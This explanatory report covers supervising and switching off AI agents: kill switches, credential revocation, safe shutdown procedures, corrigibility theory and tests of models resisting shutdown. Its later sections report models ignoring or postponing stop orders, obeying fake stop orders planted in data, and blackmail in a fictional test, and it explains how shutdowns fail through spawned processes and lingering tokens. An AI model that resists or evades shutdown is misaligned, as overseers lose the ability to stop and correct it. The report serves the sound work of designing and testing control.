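In another task, a well-chosen cue made checking easier. The agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first looked at a simple plot of the left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines did not move in opposite directions, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He could see this at a glance without reading the agent's log. But the plot could not show every fault. One of the programming languages involved numbers entries from zero and another from one, and a mix-up would attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looked plausible.

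The team also disagreed about how much to tell an agent in advance. Detailed instructions reduce the chance that it will choose a bad method, but they require the scientist to anticipate what might go wrong. Some of the team also worried about doing the agent's thinking for it. The operator of a business agent faces a similar choice. A long list of instructions may prevent known errors, but writing it takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

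Passi and Singh conclude that a person can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can and cannot do, can see the relevant parts of its work, and can control it. In their experience, developers concentrate on intervention because adding a button is easier than giving a usable account of what the agent has done. Their examples come from a team that studied completed runs, not live ones, and the examples do not show how common such failures are. But live supervision would be harder, because the scientists would have to find the same errors while the agent was still working.

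### When a human in the loop is not enough

Companies often say they keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person supervises the system and can step in. Critics say, with good reason, that this supervision is often nominal. The faulty refund agent pays one customer every second, so a supervisor who needs ten seconds to check a refund falls nine refunds further behind with each check. There can also be more alerts than any reasonable team can read, as with the 1,089 alerts a day. And the testers in Anthropic's study became less attentive within a single session.

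Passi and Singh argue that an agent that is nearly always right can be harder to supervise than a less reliable one, because people become complacent and the remaining errors are harder to spot. A supervisor who has approved 2,000 correct refunds has had little practice at recognising a wrong one.

Nominal supervision can also be unfair to the supervisor. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure that others caused, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If the shop's night supervisor has ten seconds for each refund and cannot see the return records, it makes little sense to hold that person responsible for the $96,500.

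One reply to the critics is to ask people for fewer and better-chosen decisions. At 20 seconds each, checking all 8,640 of the shop's daily refunds would take 48 hours, or six people working eight-hour shifts. If only 1% of refunds exceed $200, checking just those takes about half an hour, so the supervisor can spend several minutes on a doubtful one. Automatic checks have to cover the other 99%. Passi and Singh call for deliberately adding such points of friction where a small error could become a serious one, so that a person can inspect or redirect the work. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers, likewise tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions even when its monitor is running, because the monitor can miss problems.

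Another option is to make the agent pause when nobody answers an alert. Many approval systems already do this for single actions, which don't go ahead without approval. After an alert, however, the agent often continues until someone stops it. If the shop's software halted the refund agent after two minutes without an answer, the loss would be $12,500. Claude Code has a similar default when it runs without a user present: it ends the run if its actions are repeatedly blocked.

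Pausing by default means that false alerts will interrupt useful work. How serious this is depends on the quality of the alerts. In the example with 100,000 runs a day, pausing after every alert from the first check would interrupt one harmless run in 100. Pausing only the runs that both checks flagged would interrupt about one in 2,000. Most businesses could probably tolerate that, so pausing by default is practical for an operator that can run a second check.

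Neither remedy works if the supervisor lacks time or authority. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations state who can stop an agent, revoke its access or make it repeat a task, and that they count this as part of the person's job instead of adding it to a full workload. At the shop, the night supervisor should be able to pause the refund agent without calling a manager, and should not get into trouble if the alert turns out to be false.

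Pausing by default also depends on the agent being able to stop safely at any moment. The refund agent can stop safely between payments, but the server agent may not be able to when it has moved half of a database to a new machine.

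## Switching an agent off

If an engineer kills the server agent halfway through moving a database, the copying may continue, because the agent started it as a separate program. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, lists what can remain active after an agent is switched off: work it has passed to other agents, actions it has scheduled, programs it has launched, and saved instructions that other software still follows.

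An agent therefore has no single off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* makes this point about powerful AI systems that run on many computers, but it also applies to a small shop's refund agent. The agent's model probably runs on the developer's servers, the surrounding software on a cloud company's, and the payments on the payment company's. Perez concludes that the developer, the operator and the infrastructure company can each stop part of such a system, but none can stop all of it.

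An operator can stop an agent without the model's cooperation, because ordinary software carries out the model's actions. Perez notes that closing an account or cutting a connection stops that software whatever the model writes. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) treats a request to stop as one an agent might not follow, and recommends killing the agent's process and revoking its credentials to make sure it stops.

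### What there is to stop

The table lists stops from narrowest to widest. The speeds are rough and assume the operator has prepared each stop in advance.

| What to stop | Who can do it | How fast | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Software or a supervisor that checks tool calls | At once, if the request has not gone out | Nothing else |
| A session | The operator, sometimes the user | Seconds, though a tool call in progress may finish | One customer's conversation |
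| The agent | The operator | Seconds | All its current tasks |
| Agents it started | The operator, or another company if the agent is outside | Seconds with a complete list, hours without one | Other work those agents do |
| Passwords and access keys | Whoever issued them | Seconds to an hour or more | Any program that shares a key |
| Network connections | The operator's network staff or the cloud company | Seconds to minutes | Monitoring, and staff access to the agent |
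| The account with a supplier | The account holder or the supplier | Minutes to hours | Every service on the account |
| The servers | The operator or the cloud company | Minutes | Everything else on them, and any unsaved records |
| The model, for all users | The developer | Hours | Every product that uses the model |

Cancelling an agent's access often takes longer than people expect. Many services give a program a temporary pass, called an access token, and accept it until it expires. Microsoft's tokens last an hour by default. The login company Okta tells administrators to disable three items by hand to stop an agent, and warns that the agent's existing tokens still work until they expire unless someone also revokes them. If the refund agent's payment access worked this way, an hour's delay could cost the shop $180,000.

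Some services now recheck access as soon as an account changes. Microsoft calls this continuous access evaluation and introduced it for its email, Teams and SharePoint services. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses its use for program identities, the kind an agent would normally have. An operator has to check that each service the agent uses supports the feature, since one that doesn't will still accept the old token.

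Helper agents may have their own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of helpers. But a helper may be doing legitimate work for someone else. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose letting a shared helper continue only if it has valid permission that doesn't depend on the stopped agent.

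A stop can affect more users or programs than anyone wants if the operator can't separate them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Similarly, if the shop's refund agent and checkout shared a payment key, revoking the key to stop the agent would also stop sales, so each agent should have its own key.

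### Hard and controlled stops

A hard stop immediately removes an agent's ability to act, whatever it is in the middle of. A controlled stop first brings unfinished work to a safe state. Makers of industrial machines have long distinguished between the two. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which have rough equivalents for agents:

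| Category | On a machine | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Hard stop |
| 1 | Bring the machine to rest under power, then cut the power | Controlled stop |
| 2 | Bring the machine to rest and leave the power on | Pause, with the agent's keys still valid |

An emergency stop is a function of the machine, while a stop category describes how the machine comes to rest. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* calls it a common misconception that the two terms mean the same thing. ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override the machine's other functions. The standard treats the stop as a complementary measure because a button does not keep anyone away from the hazard. For the same reason, a stop button for an agent does not replace spending limits.

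According to *Stop Categories*, a technical blog post, both standards restrict emergency stops to categories 0 and 1, although one Canadian standard also permits category 2, which leaves the power on. A machine with its power on can still hurt someone. Similarly, a scheduled job or an impatient colleague can restart a paused agent. A pause is useful while a supervisor investigates an alert, but the shop should not rely on it in an emergency.

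The right stop depends on the work that it interrupts:

- A half-finished bank transfer usually needs a controlled stop. If the agent has taken money out of one account but not yet paid it into the other, a hard stop leaves the money in neither. The software should finish or reverse that transfer, start no more, and then revoke the agent's access. If the bank handles both halves as one instruction, a hard stop does no damage, but it does not prevent the transfer either.
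- A database change can often survive a hard stop. Most databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so they discard an unfinished one when the connection breaks. Moving a whole database involves many transactions, and it should stop at a point where staff know exactly what has moved.
- A moving robot depends on its load and its brakes. Cutting the power may let an arm coast or drop what it is holding, so category 1 is often safer. If the robot needs power to hold a load safely, category 2 may suit an ordinary stop, but an emergency stop then needs a mechanical brake or a support that works without power.

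Separate software, rather than the faulty agent, should handle the cleanup during a controlled stop. If the cleanup isn't finished within a time limit, that software should make a hard stop anyway. For the shop, a limit of 30 seconds would be plenty.

### Shutting down the refund agent

Suppose the agent is again paying out 60 wrong refunds a minute, and the supervisor orders a shutdown. The shop could follow these steps:

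1. Block new actions. The program that handles the agent's tool calls refuses every refund, whichever agent or job requests it, and freezes any refunds waiting in the queue. The agent is still running, but it can no longer pay anyone.
2. Revoke the agent's keys for payments, customer records and email, along with any keys it has passed on. Staff need their own access to the payment company, or they will be unable to cancel anything.
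3. Deal with the refunds under way. Those that have not left the shop stay frozen. If a refund has gone out but no result has come back, staff look it up with the payment company by its reference number and cancel it if they can. They should not send it again just because the reply is missing.
4. Stop scheduled jobs and helper agents, then end the agent's own process. A nightly job might retry every refund that failed during the day, including all those refused in step 1. Lu describes another trap, a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Staff have to disable that task before they stop the agent.
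5. Save the records. Staff copy the traces, settings and stored memory before anyone deletes or rebuilds the server, and they suspend automatic deletion.
6. Reverse what they can. Staff cancel refunds that are still within the payment company's deadline, ask customers to return the rest, and correct the order records one by one. Restoring last night's copy of the database would be quicker, but it would also erase today's genuine orders.
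7. Decide who may restart the agent, and on what evidence.

The first step in switching an agent off should come before any diagnosis. Knight Capital lost most of its 45 minutes trying to diagnose the problem first. At $50 a second, a ten-minute delay would cost the shop $30,000.

Somebody also has to confirm that the shutdown worked. Lu recommends an independent check for running programs, pending tasks and remaining access. When the danger is urgent, this check should come after the shutdown. Zhu and Wang's system reports that the agent's authority has ended, that it has not ended, or that the evidence is insufficient. If a service fails to reply, the system reports insufficient evidence, however long staff wait. The shop could add a simple outside check by watching the bank's records for new refunds.

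Some harm may remain after an agent is switched off. Lu points out that a shutdown cannot necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system or recover information that has already been sent out.

### Who may restart it

Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. For example, a shop's night supervisor can halt its refund agent on suspicion of a fault, since a needless halt only delays refunds. Restarting the agent while it is still faulty could cost thousands of dollars, so the shop could require approval for a restart from both the head of customer service, who is responsible for refunds, and an engineer who did not make the repair.

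They should see an explanation of the fault, the result of the independent check, and a test of the repaired agent on the refunds that went wrong and on a normal day's requests. The test should use a copy of the payment system that cannot move real money. If nobody can explain the fault, the agent might be safe to use for looking up orders, but it should not get its payment tool back.

Lu also requires evaluators to check the configuration and review any saved information before they reuse it. This matters for an agent with lasting memory. If a customer has persuaded the agent to ignore the refund policy and it has saved a note to do so, restarting it with the same memory may bring back the fault.

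An agent may also repeat work it has already done. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested what happens when an agent takes an action, pauses for approval and then resumes. The earlier action ran a second time in two of the five agent frameworks tested for this, the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. The other three kept a record of completed work. If an action repeats, a refund agent could pay customers twice. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a unique reference, if its payment company rejects duplicates.

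A restart can also be gradual. After Anthropic withdrew its models in June, it trained a classifier to block the method shown to bypass their safeguards. It then restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Perez observes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit such conditions for reopening. The shop could give the agent new keys and a tenth of its usual work, with a cap of $500 in ten minutes, while staff handle the other refunds.

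### Why stops fail

The most common mistake is probably to kill the agent's process and assume that everything has stopped. Zhu and Wang give an example in which the controlling software receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's original token and sees the process end. These observations are all correct, but the agent's work continues because a queue at another company has already accepted a message from the agent, and a program there can still act on it.

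In three test runs that relied on cancellation or on ending the agent's authority centrally, a scheduled action still went through. In two runs that also installed a block at the service receiving the action, the service rejected it. The tests involved no real outside companies, so they show how the failure works but not how common it is. The shop's equivalent block is at the payment program, so the procedure starts there.

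An agent framework's own stop button may not be enough either. In all six frameworks Khan tested, with at least one kind of tool, an action could still take effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled. The test programs were deliberately simple, and some of the frameworks cancelled other kinds of tools correctly. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every action has to pass through. The gate blocked all the failures found in the tests, but it cannot stop actions that bypass it.

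Restart scripts can undo a shutdown. Operators often run a program that restarts any software that crashes, because most crashes are accidents. The program may mistake a deliberate stop for a crash and start a new copy of the refund agent seconds after an engineer stops it, possibly with valid keys. Staff should disable the automatic restart before stopping the agent, or have the agent's software check for a stop order whenever it starts.

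A stop button can also fail along with the system it is meant to stop. If the shop's engineers stop the server agent from a web page that runs on the servers the agent manages, one bad command could take down both the website and the button. TechTarget recommends keeping the switch outside the agent's reasoning and instructions, but the shop should also keep it on separate servers with a separate login. Even a separate stop can be attacked. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the plant's safety controllers.

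A useful backup is to give the agent keys that expire every few minutes unless a separate system renews them. If the off button and the network both fail, the agent still soon loses its access. However, a fault in the renewal system stops every agent that depends on it.

Finally, other services may depend on the agent. The shop's website might get the status of each refund from it, and the accounts department might use its daily totals. The server agent might be the only thing that restarts a failed payment server at night. These dependencies can develop without anyone planning them, and staff may discover them only when they switch the agent off.

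Lu says that if a service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops. There is no time to arrange one during a runaway loss, so the shop should search its traces beforehand for systems that call the agent and prepare a simple substitute for each, such as a website notice that refunds are delayed. For the server agent, the substitute may be an engineer on call. Without these preparations, a supervisor may hesitate to stop the agent, knowing that stopping it will cause damage and only suspecting that letting it continue will.

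### A commercial kill switch

MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. The company claims that an operator can use it to stop a single request, a session, one agent or a whole customer account, and can later return an agent to exactly the state it was in before. MuleSoft also claimed to Axios that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it."

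MuleSoft's instructions, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describe a more limited switch. It blocks an agent's access to model proxies, which relay traffic between agents and the AI models they use. Customers have to install the block on each proxy, and it works only on gateways they manage themselves. A person has to review the flagged activity before the product quarantines an agent, so the delay still includes the time the supervisor takes to decide.

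Cutting off the model is an effective way to end an agent's cycle, because the agent can't choose its next action without it. But the cutoff doesn't recall a refund that the payment company has already received, and a program that the agent launched earlier may keep running without the model. An agent that can reach a model without going through a protected proxy would also escape the block. The shop could use the product to stop one agent without disturbing the others, but it would still need its own block on payments.

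The promise to restore an agent's exact earlier state is attractive after a false alarm, but keeping it after a real fault could also restore the faulty memory or settings. The instructions describe only restoring an agent's access to the model.

Other products use the name "kill switch" for different things. MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes one that rejects every tool call passing through an organisation's gateway, with no grace period. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes one that detects when a badly configured trigger keeps starting an agent on the same record, and stops the trigger to avoid needless charges. MintMCP's switch would halt all the shop's agents at once if their tools ran through that gateway. ServiceNow's might not affect the faulty refund agent, since each refund could involve a different order.

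### Models with published weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because customers reached it through services that Anthropic could cut off. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, gives up this power. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and powerful enough computers can run the model without contacting the developer.

The developer can remove the download page, but existing copies will still work. It can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it. It may be able to sue a company that breaks the licence, but a lawsuit is slow and requires knowing who is running the model. People may also have altered their copies and passed them on under other names.

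Other parties can still stop particular copies. If the shop runs its refund agent on a published model, it can block the agent's payments and revoke its keys as before. A cloud company can close the account of a customer who misuses such a model on its servers. But if a stranger runs an agent on private machines, its targets can usually only block it from their own systems, unless the authorities find the machines. Proposed chips that run only with authorisation might let someone stop such copies, but only on machines that contain those chips.

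Published weights also benefit the shop, because no developer can withdraw the model it depends on. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 had to find a substitute or wait, in some cases for almost three weeks.

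## Whether AI systems accept being stopped

People often try to stop an agent by telling it to stop. Whether this works depends on the model. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 that capable agents would have reasons to resist being stopped, and have more recently begun to measure how often models carry on after being told to stop.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to keep running

If someone switches off a refund agent after it has handled 200 of 500 requests, 300 customers go unpaid. An agent that picks whatever actions best complete its task therefore has a reason to stay on, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a philosophical critique, sets out the argument in three steps:

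1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps running.
2. Agents with such goals are therefore likely to try to keep running.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

He objects that the first step considers one goal at a time, while an agent may have several. If it also cares about its operator's wishes, these may outweigh the unpaid refunds. The second step assumes that agents work out which actions best serve their goals and then take them, but some philosophers doubt that AI systems do this. The third step does not settle the cases that worry people most. If an agent's own actions were about to cause a catastrophe, continuing would ruin many of the goals it might have, so the same reasoning could favour shutdown.

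These objections weaken the argument as a prediction of human extinction, which is Thorstad's subject, but they are less reassuring for a shop. An operator usually stops an agent because it is doing something wrong, so the operator can't assume that it has the right goals in the right proportions. A faulty refund agent is also just working through a queue of customers, not pursuing anything catastrophic.

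Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar put the argument in mathematical form in 2023. Training covers only some situations, so many reward functions (rules that score outcomes) fit everything the agent experienced. Krakovna and Kramar assumed that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these functions, and considered a new situation in which it can either shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. If the agent values the future nearly as much as the present, swapping the scores of these two outcomes turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. At most half of the functions therefore favour shutdown, and the share falls as the number of alternatives to shutdown grows.

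Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because models generalize from familiar cases to new ones. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This seems right, but it means an agent's response to a stop order depends on what its training happened to include. Thorstad accepts that more practice with shutdown requests during training could improve safety.

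### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent does better by leaving its off switch alone. Stuart Russell, a co-author, had summed up why an agent might resist being switched off with the remark "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the game, a robot is considering an action but is unsure whether the person it works for would want it. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

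Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If the person always decides correctly, the choices compare like this:

| Robot's choice | Action is good (80%) | Action is bad (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 8 |

A robot with the same goals as a sensible person does best to wait for that person's decision before acting, because the person will allow good actions and block harmful ones. The robot loses nothing by being switched off, since this happens only when its action would have done harm.

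People make mistakes, however. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

Waiting beats acting at once only if *e* is below one third. The robot's confidence matters too. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the robot should wait only for a person who errs less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is completely certain never gains by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. Sometimes that is desirable. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

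In the game, waiting for approval is worth less when the person is inattentive. The testers in Anthropic's experiment let through 86% of the dangerous commands. If the person in the game does the same and approves 97% of good actions, waiting is worth about 4.3, barely more than acting without asking.

The result depends on several assumptions. The robot has to aim at what the person values and be realistically unsure what that is. The person has to act on those values at least roughly, and understand what the robot proposes. The game has only one round, waiting carries no penalty, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Making a robot as unsure as possible is not a solution, because the robot would then be of little use.

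Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when the person's reasoning is limited, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. Without it, even a robot helping a perfectly rational person sometimes did best by avoiding shutdown, and letting the two exchange a limited amount of information could make the robot defer less often. These results are a serious difficulty for the approach, because an agent that has read thousands of records will usually know things its supervisor does not.

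An earlier objection concerns how the agent resolves its uncertainty. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a hypothetical agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure how. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

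### Agents that learn from interruptions

An agent that accepts being stopped once may still learn to avoid being stopped again. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error from rewards. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and staff then shut the robot down and carry it inside to keep it dry, so it gets no reward. Outdoor work therefore averages at most 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, which the staff did not intend.

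Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate of how valuable each action is in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best action available next
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the action the agent actually takes next

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a supervisor interrupts the agent and forces it to take an action that earns little, Sarsa includes that action in its update and lowers its estimate for whatever led to the interruption. Q-learning uses the best available action regardless of what the agent was made to do, so the interruption has no lasting effect on its estimates. Sarsa can be corrected with a small change, which is to use the action the agent would have chosen itself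 during an interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that both Q-learning and the altered Sarsa eventually behave as if they will never be interrupted again. They also proved a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any computable, deterministic environment. This result is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown.

However, an agent that people always interrupt at the same point never learns what happens after it. The proofs therefore require that the button sometimes has no effect, although the chance of this shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. Few shops would accept that for an agent with access to their payments, though developers could accept it in a simulation.

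It is also unclear how far the result extends to today's agents. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's behaviour directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods of this general type can easily be made safe to interrupt. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes policy gradient, like Sarsa, as unsafe in its basic form but sometimes fixable with a simple change. Even a successful fix covers only what an agent learns from interruptions, and does not prevent an agent that is trying to finish its task from ignoring a stop order.

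### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues asked whether a designer could write goals that make an agent indifferent to its off switch. They wanted an agent that would meet five requirements:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent the press.
3. It does not try to cause the press.
4. Any agents it builds also obey the button.
5. It otherwise does its job as well as it can.

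Developers can score an agent on its work while the stop button is unpressed and on shutting down once someone presses it, but the shutdown score is hard to set. Suppose a day's work earns the agent 10 points, a proper shutdown earns 2, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. Its expected score is 6. If it can block the button and lose only 1 point by doing so, it gets 9, so it blocks the button. Raising the shutdown score to 20 creates the opposite problem. The agent's expected score is then 15 if it leaves the button alone and 20 if it gets someone to press it, which it can do effectively by misbehaving.

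Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction called utility indifference. When someone presses the button, the agent receives its score for shutting down plus an adjustment:

adjustment = expected score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does

The agent now expects the same total utility whether or not the shutdown button is pressed, so it has no reason to give up anything to influence the outcome. It also shuts down when told to, so the correction seems to meet most of the requirements.

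Soares and colleagues showed that utility indifference fails in two ways. One is that an indifferent agent places no value on keeping the shutdown button working. If it writes the software for a fleet of construction machines, it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make them obey a shutdown command. The formula compensates the agent for any loss, so it loses nothing if the fleet ignores the button.

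The agent also considers only the cases where nobody presses the button, which makes it misjudge the risk of bad outcomes. Suppose it scores 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would expect to score 10. Such an agent would arrange its own shutdown whenever things went badly, which breaks the third requirement.

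The fourth requirement resembles a practical problem with stopping agents, since programs an agent has launched can keep running after it stops. *Human Control* (2023) accounts for this in its definition, which treats the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown of the system, including any agents it has created, as separate events.

### Thornley's theorem and proposed solutions

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, asked in 2024 how general the difficulty is. Thorstad summarises his first theorem, which rests on six assumptions about an agent:

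- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It likes a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It doesn't mind when probability shifts between outcomes it considers equally good.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, whichever it expects to lead to a better result. It leaves the button alone only when it has no preference between the two.

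Thorstad accepts the first five assumptions for the sake of argument but disputes how the sixth is used. In the theorem, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. A request changes what the agent should believe, since it is evidence that carrying on may do harm. It also changes what the agent's choices mean, because carrying on would now be disobedience. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent that respects people's wishes may similarly care about disobeying a request even if it doesn't otherwise care about the button.

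Thornley has argued that training an agent specifically to dislike tampering would be difficult. Thorstad replies that this matters only if the agent is otherwise willing to ignore people's wishes, which the theorem does not show. Thorstad is right about the theorem, but an operator would be relying on the model to respect the operator's wishes, and would have to establish by testing that the particular model does.

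Thornley's own solution is to train agents to have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time, while still preferring to do well within whatever time they have. Cullen and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, trained agents this way in gridworlds, simple games where an agent moves between squares and collects coins. They scored each agent's neutrality by how evenly it chose between the available game lengths. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent picks each one half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. The trained agents scored close to the maximum for neutrality and played well for whichever length they chose.

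Thorstad objects that this neutrality gives up too much reward. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long game yields 100, a neutral agent still picks each half the time and averages about 50, and the loss grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss. The loss might be smaller in a business, though, where ordinary software can decide how long an agent runs, so the shop doesn't need its refund agent to protect its own running time.

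*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's final goal. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate people into switching it off, for example by doing something alarming. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem.

### Tests with an announced shutdown

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. As Thorstad describes the design, each model worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told not to.

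The wording of the instruction strongly affected how often models resisted shutdown. With no instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told the models to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and fell to 2% only when the message put shutdown above everything else. Surprisingly, models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. This may be why the highest figure is above 72%.

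Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that the models may simply have been confused, since they had orders both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown. When the two researchers told three leading models exactly how to allow the shutdown, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they gave a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace the model.

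Schlatter and colleagues also found that clearer instructions reduced resistance, which partly supports this explanation. But confusion about priorities can't easily account for Grok 4's 67%, since the instruction already gave shutdown priority over the task. Thorstad adds that the study used a single harmless task and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

The reason an agent keeps going after being told to stop matters less to an operator than it does in the debate about AI's motives. A supervisor who types "stop" during a runaway loss has no time to test different wordings, and an agent that continues out of confusion loses as much money as one that continues deliberately.

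Thorstad also describes an Anthropic test in which the model Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and responded with blackmail. The case shows that a model can go further than ignoring an order, but a single invented scenario is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

### Tests on models from 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tested how seven models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6, respond to an order to stop. The researchers inserted the order into recordings of agents at work, then gave each model the recording up to that point to see what it would do next. The recordings covered 50 software repairs, 50 command-line tasks and 50 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Each model was tested with six versions of the order at ten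 positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

In the main tests, a model could check a digital signature to confirm that a stop order came from its operator, and its instructions explained how to stop, postpone or refuse. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of the software repairs, 3.6% of the command-line tasks and 1.4% of the real sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check or its instructions. In the table, the first four columns of figures show how often each model failed to stop. The last shows how many it obeyed of the 32 fake stop orders that the researchers had planted in files and other data it read.

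| Model | Repairs, with check | Repairs, no check | Command line, with check | Command line, no check | Fake orders obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
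| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 always stopped in the command-line tasks when it could check the order, but it failed to stop in 23% of tests when it could not. That is partly sensible, because an outsider could easily disable an agent that obeys any text telling it to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed genuine orders without a check, but it also obeyed 26 of the 32 fake ones. The signature check may not account for all of the improvement, because it came with clear instructions on how to stop, which might have helped on their own, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation would predict.

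Doubt about who sent the order does not explain every failure. In the real programming sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that it was genuine. Some of these look like clerical errors, since in nearly a fifth of the failures the model agreed to stop but chose the response for postponing. In others, the model tried to finish its task first. Kimi K3 confirmed that one order was genuine but still asked to postpone the shutdown because its repair was complete but not yet submitted. In another test, when told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

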